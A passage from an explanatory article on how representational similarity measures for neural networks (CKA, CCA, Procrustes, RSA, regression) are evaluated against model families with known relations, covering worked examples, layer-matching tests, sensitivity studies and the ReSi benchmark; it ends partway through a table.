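# Testing Measures of Representational Similarity on Models Whose True Relations Are Known

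## What similarity measures compute and why no ground truth says which is right

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, each of which produces one number, its activation, for every input. The activations in a hidden layer (one between input and output) are the network's representation of that input. Researchers compare representations across networks to find out, for example, whether two networks that started from different random weights learned the same thing, what changes with extra width or depth, how closely a small network imitates a large one, or whether a model of vision processes pictures as the visual cortex does. A representational similarity measure is a rule that turns two representations into one score.

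In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe more than 50 ways to compare networks and note that different representational measures can give materially different results on the same pair. Checking the measures would be easy if somebody knew the true similarity of a few hundred pairs of networks, but nobody does, and not only because data are scarce. Some researchers have therefore begun to build networks whose relations they fix in advance and test which measures recover them.

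### From activations to a score

A network's representation matrix records the activations of one layer's p units on n inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. X denotes the first network's matrix and Y the second's.

The rows of X and Y correspond because both networks received the same inputs, but the columns do not. If two units in a layer are swapped, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, yet two columns of its table have traded places. The role each unit takes on depends on the seed, the random number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The two layers may also differ in width, and a pattern that one network carries in a single unit may be spread over several units in the other. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) states the problem generally: the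 two systems share no coordinates, so there is nothing to correlate directly, and nobody can say what the two should agree about without knowing what a given dimension encodes, which nobody does.

Measures get around this either by comparing relations among the rows or by fitting a map from one set of columns to the other. Both approaches ignore some differences between representations. A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if the change leaves the score the same. Reordering the units is the mildest such change. A rotation mixes the units but preserves every distance and angle between inputs. Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations by the same number. An invertible linear map can stretch one direction and shrink another, so it generally changes distances and angles, but it loses no information.

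The formulas below assume that each column has mean zero. In them, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M (the Frobenius norm), and Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged.

Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is the usual choice in machine learning. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. It starts from the table of inner products between inputs, XXᵀ, whose entry for inputs i and j is large when the two inputs drive the units in the same way. The score is the overlap of the two networks' tables, normalised to lie between 0 and 1:

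linear CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the score responds to global geometry, so it is high when the two networks align largely the same pairs of inputs. Rotating a representation or scaling it equally in all directions leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it along a single direction changes the score.

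Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older and comes from neuroscience, where it served to compare kinds of measurement that have no units in common. One computes the distance between every pair of inputs within X, does the same within Y, and correlates the two lists of n(n−1)/2 distances:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation, over all pairs i < j, of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

RSA requires the user to choose both the distance d and the kind of correlation, and these choices determine its invariances. For example, rotating a representation has no effect under Euclidean distance but generally changes the result when the distance is based on correlating activity patterns across units. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute notes that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent if RSA includes a step that subtracts means.

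Procrustes analysis searches for the rotation (reflections count) that brings one representation closest to the other, and reports the distance that remains:

Procrustes(X, Y) = min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S)

where S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The form on the right also works when the widths differ. Zero means identical up to rotation. Procrustes is a true metric: it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that both lie close to a third cannot lie far from each other. Overall size counts, unless the user first scales both matrices to the same norm.

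Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs, then the best pair uncorrelated with those, and so on until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. Because the weights are free, applying any invertible linear map to either representation does not change the score. Two variants are less permissive. SVCCA first discards low-variance directions, usually keeping enough directions to account for 99 percent of the variance. PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations whose directions account for more of one network's activity.

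Linear predictivity asks how well a linear regression reconstructs one representation from the other:

R²(X → Y) = 1 − min over B of ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

The linear regression score treats the predictor X and the target Y differently. It is unchanged by any invertible linear map of X, but only by rotation and isotropic scaling of Y. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their fit to brain recordings, uses a regularised version of this regression. The common form of regularisation is ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

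Nearest-neighbour overlap, or Jaccard similarity, depends only on local structure. For each input, the measure finds the k nearest inputs in X and the k nearest in Y, then divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one. The score is the average of this ratio over all inputs. Rotation and isotropic scaling do not change it.

### Three small networks

An example with four inputs is enough to set these measures against each other. Take two patterns of response,

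a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1).

A unit's responses to four inputs can follow pattern a, which separates the first two inputs from the last two, or pattern b, which separates the odd-numbered inputs from the even-numbered ones. The two patterns are uncorrelated. Network X has the units (a, b), network Y has (3a, b), and network Z has the single unit (3a). Is X or Z more like Y?

For CKA, XᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 36 and 4, and YᵀX has 12 and 4, with zeros elsewhere. For X and Y, the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160 and the denominator is √32 · √1312 ≈ 204.9, which gives 0.78. For Y and Z, the numerator is 36² = 1296 and the denominator is √1312 · 36 ≈ 1304, which gives 0.99. By this measure, Y is much closer to Z than to X.

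Regression gives the opposite order. Multiplying X's first unit by three and keeping the second gives Y exactly, so R² is 1. Regression from Z recovers 3a but nothing of b. The squared activations of Y sum to 36 + 4 = 40, and Z accounts for 36 of that, so R² is 0.9.

The other measures scatter:

| Measure | X and Y | Z and Y | Closer to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 0.99 | Z |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | 4 | 2 | Z |
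| RSA, Euclidean distance, ordinary correlation | 0.56 | 1.00 | Z |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.87 | tie |
| Mean CCA correlation | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Linear predictivity of Y (R²) | 1.00 | 0.90 | X |

CKA and regression differ because they weigh variance differently. In Y, pattern a has nine times the variance of pattern b. Regression weights the two in that proportion. CKA uses squared variances, so a counts 81 times as much as b, and lacking b lowers a network's score by less than 0.01. CCA cannot distinguish the pairs because Z's only pattern lies within Y and the score averages over the narrower layer. RSA's result depends on the choice of correlation, a setting few readers would think to check. Neighbour overlap depends on k. With k = 1, each input has the same nearest neighbour in Y and Z, while every input in X has two equally near neighbours. With k = 2, X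 and Y agree perfectly and the ties are in Z.

Even though every activation of all three networks is visible, whether X or Z is closer to Y depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a later layer can freely rescale its inputs, X is as good as Y and Z has lost something. If the purpose is to compare which inputs the networks place near each other, Z matches Y better.

### Every invariance is a choice

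Much of the methodological debate has been about which changes to a representation should leave its similarity score the same. The case for including all invertible linear maps is based on the next layer. Suppose that layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, offsets β and a nonlinear function σ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output the same. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a change that doesn't affect how the network operates shouldn't affect the score either, which led them to a form of CCA. By that reasoning, X and Y in the example are the same representation.

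Kornblith and colleagues object on several grounds, one of which is a theorem. If X and Y both have rank n, the number of inputs, then a measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must give X and Y the same score against any third representation. When the width equals n, both matrices are square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y turns X into Y exactly. Such a measure therefore gives no information about layers with at least as many units as there are inputs, and some convolutional networks have layers with more units than their training sets have images.

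They also argue that full linear invariance ignores how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes progress first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes the result of training. Networks trained from different random seeds also tend to share their largest directions of variation. A measure with full linear invariance gives the same score to two networks that match only in these directions as to two that match only in the directions in which they vary least.

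Kornblith and colleagues choose invariance to rotation and isotropic scaling. Rotations include reorderings of the units, they preserve distances, and if the initial weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training runs. A measure that was also invariant to rescaling each unit separately would have to be invariant to every invertible linear map, because rotations and separate rescalings together generate all such maps.

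Their theorem is decisive when a layer is wide and the inputs are few, but it matters little for a narrow layer and ten thousand inputs. In that case, the dispute is over whether a measure should reflect what training tends to produce or what a later layer could read out. Rotation invariance can also discard useful information. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives the example of word representations whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark"; rotating them makes the axes uninterpretable. More generally, a network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so individual units can matter in ways that no rotation-invariant score can reflect.

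*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) defines a family of measures with a parameter α between 0 and 1. The measure is CCA at α = 0 and Procrustes at α = 1, and in between it partly evens out the variances of the different directions. In the example, the angle between the aligned representations at α = 0 is 0° for X and Y and 45° for Z and Y. At α = 1, it is 27° for X and Y and 18° for Z and Y. The network closer to Y therefore changes from X to Z at some intermediate α, and there is no mathematical basis for calling any one value of α correct.

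### Why the truth is missing

The choice of similarity measure is risky because there is no general ground truth to check it against. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), explains that models differ in many respects at once. Two image classifiers may have the same accuracy but differ in how well they cope with blurred pictures, whether they rely on texture or shape, what data they were trained on, and how closely they resemble human observers. A pair can be close in one respect and far apart in another, so no single number can accurately describe their similarity in every respect.

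Without ground truth, researchers have mostly judged measures by internal evidence. Khaous and Wisniewski list three kinds: agreement with other measures, a measure's own stability, and its response to perturbations "whose importance is argued rather than observed". Their short history gives examples. Kornblith and colleagues rejected CCA partly because it makes trained and untrained networks look alike, which is a fault if one already believes they differ. Ding and colleagues (2021) altered representations in ways they had independent reason to think important, and found that only some measures detected the changes. Davari and colleagues (2023) showed that one can push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes. These studies give useful warnings, but none supplies a pair of networks with a known degree of similarity. Khaous and Wisniewski add that the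 whole debate has taken the choice of inputs for granted, though it can matter more than the choice of measure.

Pooling the existing tests does not help much. Klabunde and colleagues ranked the representational measures on every comparative test they could find, but most tests covered only a handful of measures, and no measure stood out across them.

### Should a measure track behaviour?

Some researchers hold that behaviour should decide which similarity measure is right. Unlike hidden units, outputs have a fixed meaning. The column for "cat" stands for cat in both networks, so comparing outputs requires no decision about invariance. And if two networks give different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. A measure that scores such a pair as nearly identical at every layer has missed that difference,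 which is a problem for people who use similarity scores to explain or predict what networks do.

The link runs only from representations to outputs. Two networks can produce the same outputs from dissimilar representations, and proofs exist that a network's function does not determine its representations. Networks can also agree because the test inputs were easy. The survey concludes that one generally cannot expect scores for outputs and scores for representations to correlate. For linear CKA, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) cites a result that the score measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over a distribution of possible decoding tasks. The same paper warns against using the score as a proxy for equivalence on a task, because in high dimensions one can manipulate it without much change in behaviour. An average over many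 possible tasks may also reveal little about agreement on the one task that the network performs.

Williams takes the other position in The Transmitter, arguing that geometric and predictive scores measure different things. Regression tests whether one system's activity is enough to reconstruct the other's, while geometric measures test whether both systems arrange what they encode in similar ways. An artificial network may predict brain recordings very well even though the recordings predict the network poorly, and a symmetric measure cannot show that difference. Williams recommends reporting several measures and no longer ranking models on a single leaderboard.

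The view that each measure correctly answers its own question fits the X, Y and Z example, and it is hard to fault as an account of what the formulas compute. But it implies that no measure can ever be wrong. A reader who wants to know whether two networks rely on the same features still has to find out which score, if any, responds to that, and reporting five scores does not help them decide which to believe when the scores conflict.

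How often the measures conflict depends partly on mathematics and partly on the networks. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit (after rescaling) and a high R² from ridge regression. The reverse does not hold, because some pairs of representations have a ridge R² of 1 and a CKA that tends to zero. The patterns a and b show how this can happen with ordinary regression. If one network has the units (Ma, b) and another has (a, Mb), each predicts the other perfectly however large M is, but their CKA is 2M²/(M⁴ + 1), which is 0.22 for M = 3 and 0.02 for M = 10.

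Scaling is one source of the gap, and duplication is another. Nine identical copies of a unit with pattern a give the same table of inner products as one unit with pattern 3a. A network can contain these copies and still compute the same function if it divides the outgoing weight among them. The copies don't affect regression, but they do affect CKA and RSA. A high CKA is therefore a stronger finding than a low CKA, which is more ambiguous because it may reflect either a missing feature or a shared feature with a different scale.

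Yamins and Nayebi argue that on hard tasks the choice of measure matters less than all this suggests. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task and contain no redundant units, a linear match at two adjacent layers forces a match between individual units, up to rescaling. For such networks, the loosest comparison therefore agrees with the strictest. RSA and CKA agree with them only after a correction that removes the effects of scaling and duplication. How widely the theorem applies in practice depends on whether real networks have few enough redundant units, which Yamins and Nayebi leave open.

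The available figures show that similarity measures agree only partially. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison by Soni and colleagues (2024) across a large collection of models, in which ridge regression scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA. RSA and CKA correlated at 0.64 with each other, a low figure for two measures with nearly the same formula. Yamins and Nayebi also predict that, among networks that perform well, regression should follow behaviour more closely than raw RSA or CKA does. Bo and colleagues (2024) had found the opposite in a collection with many poorly performing networks and random filters, and nobody has yet run the test that would decide between the prediction and this finding.

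### Supplying a ground truth

Even if no general ground truth exists, researchers can construct one for a particular case. When setting up ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues distinguished two ways to do this.

Grounding by prediction treats the difference between two models' outputs as the truth about how different the models are. For example, ten networks that differ only in their seed form 45 pairs. The test computes how far each pair's outputs diverge, using the gap in accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between their predicted probabilities. It then checks whether pairs with more divergent outputs also get lower similarity scores. Nobody needs to know what caused the difference between the networks to run this test. But an output depends on both the representation and the classifier that reads it, so a gap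 between outputs could come from either or both. Accuracy is an especially coarse measure, since two networks can each get 90 percent right and fail on entirely different inputs. Because of the one-way link described above, a similarity measure can also score badly because it detected a real difference in representation that never affected the output.

Grounding by design builds groups of models so that models in the same group should be more alike than models in different groups. The test checks only this order, so the experimenter does not have to interpret raw scores, which can be misleading. A cosine similarity of 0.95 sounds nearly identical but corresponds to an angle of 18°, and the Procrustes distance between two random representations grows with their dimension. However, if the groups do not differ internally as intended, the test penalises measures that correctly find no difference.

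In most test beds of this second kind, the experimenter first chooses a factor to vary, such as the labels in the training data, the features available for solving the task, or the architecture. The experimenter then creates a synthetic model family, a set of networks made for the test that differ in that factor. For each setting of the factor, the experimenter trains several networks with different seeds to distinguish the factor's effect from ordinary variation between training runs. ReSi uses five networks per group.

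Researchers then have to check that the training worked. A network that was supposed to rely on a planted cue may not have learned to use it, and only testing it on inputs where the cue misleads will show this. If the check fails, the networks in the group don't share the intended property, and any verdict on the measures is worthless.

Each measure then scores every pair of networks. Three groups of five networks make 105 pairs, 30 within a group and 75 between groups. A simple way to compare the scores with the expected order is to compute the share of the 30 × 75 = 2,250 possible comparisons in which the within-group pair scores higher than the between-group pair. A perfect measure reaches 100 percent, and one whose scores are unrelated to the factor stays near 50. Some designs have a finer expected order, for example that similarity should fall steadily as the factor's settings get further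 apart.

Which measure passes the test depends on the factor used to group the networks. If an experimenter groups them by which patterns they contain, X and Y belong together, since both contain a and b, and Z stands apart. Regression then passes and CKA fails. If the experimenter instead groups the same three networks by their dominant pattern, Y and Z belong together, because X has no dominant pattern, so CKA passes and regression fails.

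## Matching layers across random seeds and deleting components

Early tests of similarity measures used ordinary networks rather than purpose-built model families. Researchers trained several copies of a network from different seeds and relied either on a plausible belief about which layers should be alike or on a measurable change in what a layer could be used for. Broader benchmarks have since replaced these tests. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), for instance, evaluates its new method on ReSi. The early results are still worth knowing, partly because they helped make CKA popular and partly because the contradictions between them are instructive.

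### Finding the same layer in another copy

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If two networks have the same architecture but different random seeds, the layer in the second network most similar to a given layer in the first should be the one at the same position. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the copies averaged 89.4 percent accuracy. Each copy has ten layers, and the test uses the nine that remain without the final layer of class scores. Searching for each layer's counterpart in the nine other networks makes 810 searches, and a measure's score is the share that identify the right layer. Guessing would score about 11 percent.

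They repeated the test on ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. Each has twelve sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8 percent of the time. The representation can be read at four points within each sublayer, and the table includes two of them.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after the attention or feed-forward step | Transformer, after the residual connection |
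|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 94.9% | 90.9% |

The first column shows the well-known result that CKA is almost perfect and the CCA family is at or near chance. But in the Transformers, every measure does far better than chance, and linear CKA trails most of the CCA variants at three of the four points. It leads them only at the remaining point, after a step that rescales each unit, where it reaches 95.6 percent. Attention and feed-forward sublayers differ consistently in scale at that point, and CCA is by construction unaffected by these differences.

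Layer width probably explains much of the contrast. The Transformer's sublayers are all equally wide, but the convolutional network narrows from about 16,000 units in its first layer to 64 in its last hidden one. CCA can combine the many directions in a very wide layer to match almost anything, so a narrow layer's best match tends to be one of the wide ones. That would also explain a score of 1.4 percent, which is well below chance. Size matters for CKA too, since its accuracy on the convolutional networks drops from 99.3 to 22.2 percent without the normalising denominator. The test therefore showed that CCA is a poor tool for comparing layers of very different widths, but it did not show that CCA fails to recognise corresponding layers in general.

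### Does equal depth mean equal representation?

The correct answers in this test assume that two copies of a network do the same work at the same depth, but training doesn't force them to. One network might do in layer 4 what another does across layers 4 and 5, and a measure that reported this accurately would score lower.

The assumption that a layer should best match the same layer in a network trained from another seed looks reasonable for small networks, but less so for larger ones. When Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times as deep, more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, as measured by CKA. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supports the CKA result. If twenty consecutive layers hold nearly the same representation, there is no reason to require that layer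 40 match layer 40 of the other network rather than layer 45.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found the same pattern in ResNets, convolutional networks with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it. In wide or deep ResNets, a long run of layers shares one dominant direction of variation, and the layers look almost identical to each other. This run, which they called the block structure, appears with every seed, but its representations are highly dissimilar from one seed to the next. Smaller ResNets have no block structure, and their layers correspond across seeds.

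These findings rest largely on CKA, the measure that the layer-matching test was supposed to validate, so they need other evidence to support them. Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the network inside the block and found little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the redundancy is real. The dissimilarity between seeds is less certain, because later work by Nguyen and colleagues traced the block structure to a few dominant images with similar characteristics, and a few extreme inputs can strongly affect CKA.

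Evidence from language models supports a looser version of the assumption. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares which texts each layer places close together, without using CKA. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were trained independently, but layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma place very similar sets of texts close together, as do layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma. Since Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, the first pair sits at 31 and 48 percent of total depth. Layers at roughly similar depths therefore resemble each other, but the depths do not line up exactly.

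Even where the assumption holds, a measure can pass the layer-matching test by responding to any property that changes with depth and stays stable across seeds. The test doesn't require it to distinguish networks that learned different things. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained to memorise random labels and with an untrained network. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers looked drastically different and were not equally useful for classification.

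### Sensitivity and specificity

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) set out two requirements borrowed from statistics. A measure should be sensitive and specific, meaning that it should respond to changes that affect behaviour but not to changes that don't.

They began with a version of the layer test on BERT, a Transformer language model from 2018 with twelve layers of 768 units. Using five pairs of copies pretrained from different seeds, they tested whether a layer is closer to the same layer in the other copy than to other layers in its own. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. Under CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network. Under Procrustes, the difference in depth outweighed the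 difference in seed only once the layers were four or five apart.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues damaged a layer by deleting its principal components, the directions along which a representation varies, ordered from most variance to least. They deleted the smallest components first and tracked probing accuracy, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier trained on what was left. The classifier had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a task where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy and the intact last layer gives 80 percent. A measure detects the damage once the distance between the damaged and original layers exceeds the usual distance between two seeds.

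| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probing accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Deleting components did not change CKA more than changing the random seed did until only about 23 of the 768 components remained. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Ding and colleagues summarise the problem as CKA's failure to detect changes outside the top ten components.

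### The 30,480 comparisons

The detection threshold depends on what one accepts as normal variation between seeds, so Ding and colleagues replaced it with a general procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in seed, depth or number of components deleted.
2. Measure a behaviour for each one, either probing accuracy or the whole model's accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from its training data.
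3. Take the representation with the best accuracy as the reference. (A poor one could be far from everything, including other poor ones that fail differently.)
4. For every representation, compute its distance from the reference and its gap in accuracy, and report the rank correlation between the two lists.

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that greater distance always goes with a greater gap, which is too much to expect from a single accuracy figure. The results below are Spearman correlations, averaged over layers when the test treats each layer separately.

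| What varies | Behaviour | Comparisons | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed, layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 120 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed, layer | Probe: sentiment | 120 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed, components deleted | Probe: sentiment | 700 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 1,200 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
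| BERT: both training seeds | Antonyms | 800 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: both training seeds | Numerical reasoning | 800 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed, layer | Probe: CIFAR-100 images | 70 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed, layer | Probe: house numbers | 70 | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 26,600 | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no results for images because there were fewer inputs than units.

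The total overstates the evidence, because the last row accounts for 87 percent of the comparisons and neither measure tracks behaviour there. For Procrustes, the correlation ranges from −0.23 to 0.17 depending on the type of corruption. Ding and colleagues present this row and the antonym and numerical tests as a challenge for future measures. They suggest that accuracy may vary too little among these models for a distance to detect. That leaves 3,740 comparisons on text and 140 on images, many of which reuse the same networks at different layers.

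They conclude that Procrustes, an old method that most earlier work had overlooked, performs consistently well. The table supports this claim of consistency better than any claim of superiority. Procrustes leads only on antonyms and, narrowly, on corrupted images. Its average over the text tests is 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On the two image probes, Procrustes comes second by Spearman's correlation and first by Kendall's, another standard rank correlation. It never does much worse than the best measure, which makes it useful to someone who doesn't know in advance what kind of difference to expect.

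### Moving CKA without changing the outputs

Ding and colleagues found that CKA hardly changed when they altered what a layer could do. Davari and colleagues were able to change CKA with almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

Their main theorem concerns shifting some of the inputs. Take a centred representation X, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs (the set S) where they are, and move all the others by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the shifted version approaches

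ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

where D is the effective number of dimensions over which X spreads its variance. The reason is that the gap between moved and unmoved inputs eventually dominates the shifted table of inner products, and the original table contains little of that pattern. The theorem also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier of average size and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the inputs have kept their positions relative to one another.

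The shift can have no effect on a later layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network. They moved the representations of one class in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, but the same linear classifier got more than 90 percent of the images right before and after the move. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but only when they moved it very far.

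They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values. Starting from a network with 85.9 percent accuracy, they added one term to the training objective that pulled the CKA between each pair of layers towards a target, and another that kept the outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.5 percent after maximising CKA between all layers and 85.4 percent after minimising it. They could also make the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while losing less than one point of accuracy. In wide ResNets, they erased the block structure and reproduced the grid of a thin network, and accuracy changed by 0.6 points or less. The training objective did not specify how to raise CKA, but the network trained to maximise it had learned to push part of one class far away from everything else in its last hidden layer, much as the theorem would suggest.

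The geometry of these representations did change, though, and a measure of geometry should detect that. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such shifts, and they urge caution mainly for models whose training the user did not control. Procrustes shares CKA's weakness: when both representations are scaled to equal size, the same algebra gives a cosine of about 0.01 for the single outlier, so Procrustes also scores the two versions as almost unrelated. CCA would barely change, because the shift affects only one direction among many.

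The results are more worrying when CKA is used as a training target. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes models trained to make neural representations from different subjects more alike. Training raised CKA within each batch, but giving that objective more weight did not improve agreement on held-out data, where mean RSA fell slightly from 0.153 to 0.135.

### Why the tests favour different measures

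CCA is good at detecting deletions but bad at ignoring differences between random seeds, and CKA is the opposite. Both results follow from CKA's extra weight on high-variance directions, as in the example of networks X, Y and Z. Kornblith and colleagues showed that mean squared CCA and linear CKA sum the same squared overlaps between principal components, but only CKA weights them by variance.

Suppose a layer has 100 components, ten with variance 9 and ninety with variance 1, so that each group holds half of the total variance. The table compares the original layer with what remains after deleting one group. CCA is the mean over all 100 original directions, and Procrustes is the cosine after the best rotation, so a score of 1 means identical for every measure.

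| Deleted | CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 small components | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| The 10 large components | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Ding and colleagues always deleted the smallest components first, which is the hardest case for CKA. Starting from the largest would have made CKA the most sensitive measure and CCA the least. Their order is defensible because probing accuracy fell as they deleted the small components, but the choice helped determine how the measures ranked. A later study deleted individual units from image classifiers. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, Procrustes and CKA tracked the resulting change in function better than the CCA measures did.

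The same weighting probably explains the layer-matching results, because Ding and colleagues suggest that noise from random seeds collects in the small components. A measure that gives almost no weight to these components can easily identify the right layer, but it is also insensitive to any useful information they contain.

Differences between seeds can affect how a model behaves, although layer matching treats them as noise. In the test with misleading word overlap, 100 copies of BERT shared the same pretraining and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. They performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues report that in the last layer, distance from the best copy correlated with the accuracy gap at 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.19 for CKA. PWCCA had failed the specificity test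 because it was too sensitive to seeds, but it did best here because some of the seed differences it picked up were related to accuracy.

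## The ReSi benchmark of models trained on altered labels, shortcuts and augmentations

ReSi runs the same six tests on 24 measures of representational similarity. Klabunde and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and released the trained networks so that anyone can test other measures on them. In earlier studies, Kornblith and colleagues tested a few measures and favoured CKA, while Ding and colleagues tested three on other tasks and favoured Procrustes.

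The networks have 14 architectures. Four are graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation graph, from its own features and those of its neighbours. Their datasets are two citation graphs, Cora and OGBN-Arxiv, and a graph of photographs, Flickr. Three are language models: BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. They classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST2) or predict whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The other seven are three ResNets, two VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and two vision Transformers. They classify photographs from ImageNet100 or CIFAR-100.

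The measures include CKA, RSA, Procrustes, linear regression, SVCCA, PWCCA and Jaccard similarity. Less familiar ones include distance correlation, which resembles CKA but uses distances instead of inner products, and three measures that summarize each representation as a single statistic and compare the two numbers. The 24 measures are somewhat less varied than their number suggests. When both matrices have norm 1, the Procrustes distance is √(2 − 2S) and the angular shape metric is arccos S, so the two always rank pairs in the same order. Two others, GULP and the eigenspace overlap score, both reduce to a sum of squared canonical correlations at the settings ReSi uses. In the benchmark's main table of examples, their scores for GraphSAGE, one of the graph networks, differ by at most 0.01 on the Flickr dataset.

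### How the families differ

Three of the six tests use synthetic model families, with five networks for each setting of the factor.

In the label test, the models differ in the share of their training labels that are random. A network can't work out a random label from the input, so it has to memorise the label. For graphs, the random label can be any class except the true one, and for images it can be any of the 100 classes. For text, Klabunde and colleagues added five labels unrelated to the sentences and drew from those.

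The shortcut test adds a cue that reveals the label and varies how often the cue is correct during training. For graphs, the cue is a class code appended to the node's features. For BERT and ALBERT, it is a special token in front of each sentence, and for SmolLM2, it is an answer in the prompt. For images, it is a dot five pixels across, placed at random and coloured according to class. SST2 has only two classes, so a cue that was always wrong would reveal the label just as reliably as one that was always right. The lowest rate for SST2 is therefore 55.8 percent, the share of the larger class. All networks are then tested on the same inputs with random cues, which mislead any network that relies on them.

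The third factor is augmentation, which alters training inputs in ways that should not change the correct answer. The graph networks train with a random share of the graph's edges removed in each pass through the data. For text, a program swaps, deletes and inserts words or replaces them with synonyms, and for images it adds random noise. The test inputs are unaltered.

Klabunde and colleagues generally trained networks at five settings, checked their accuracy, and kept only two or three settings that produced clearly different behaviour:

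| Factor | Graph networks | Language models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0, 25, 100% | 0, 75, 100% (SmolLM2: 0, 100%) | 0, 50, 75% |
| Cue matches the label | 0, 50, 100% | SST2: 55.8, 88.9, 100%; MNLI: 35.4, 83.85, 100% | 0, 75, 100% |
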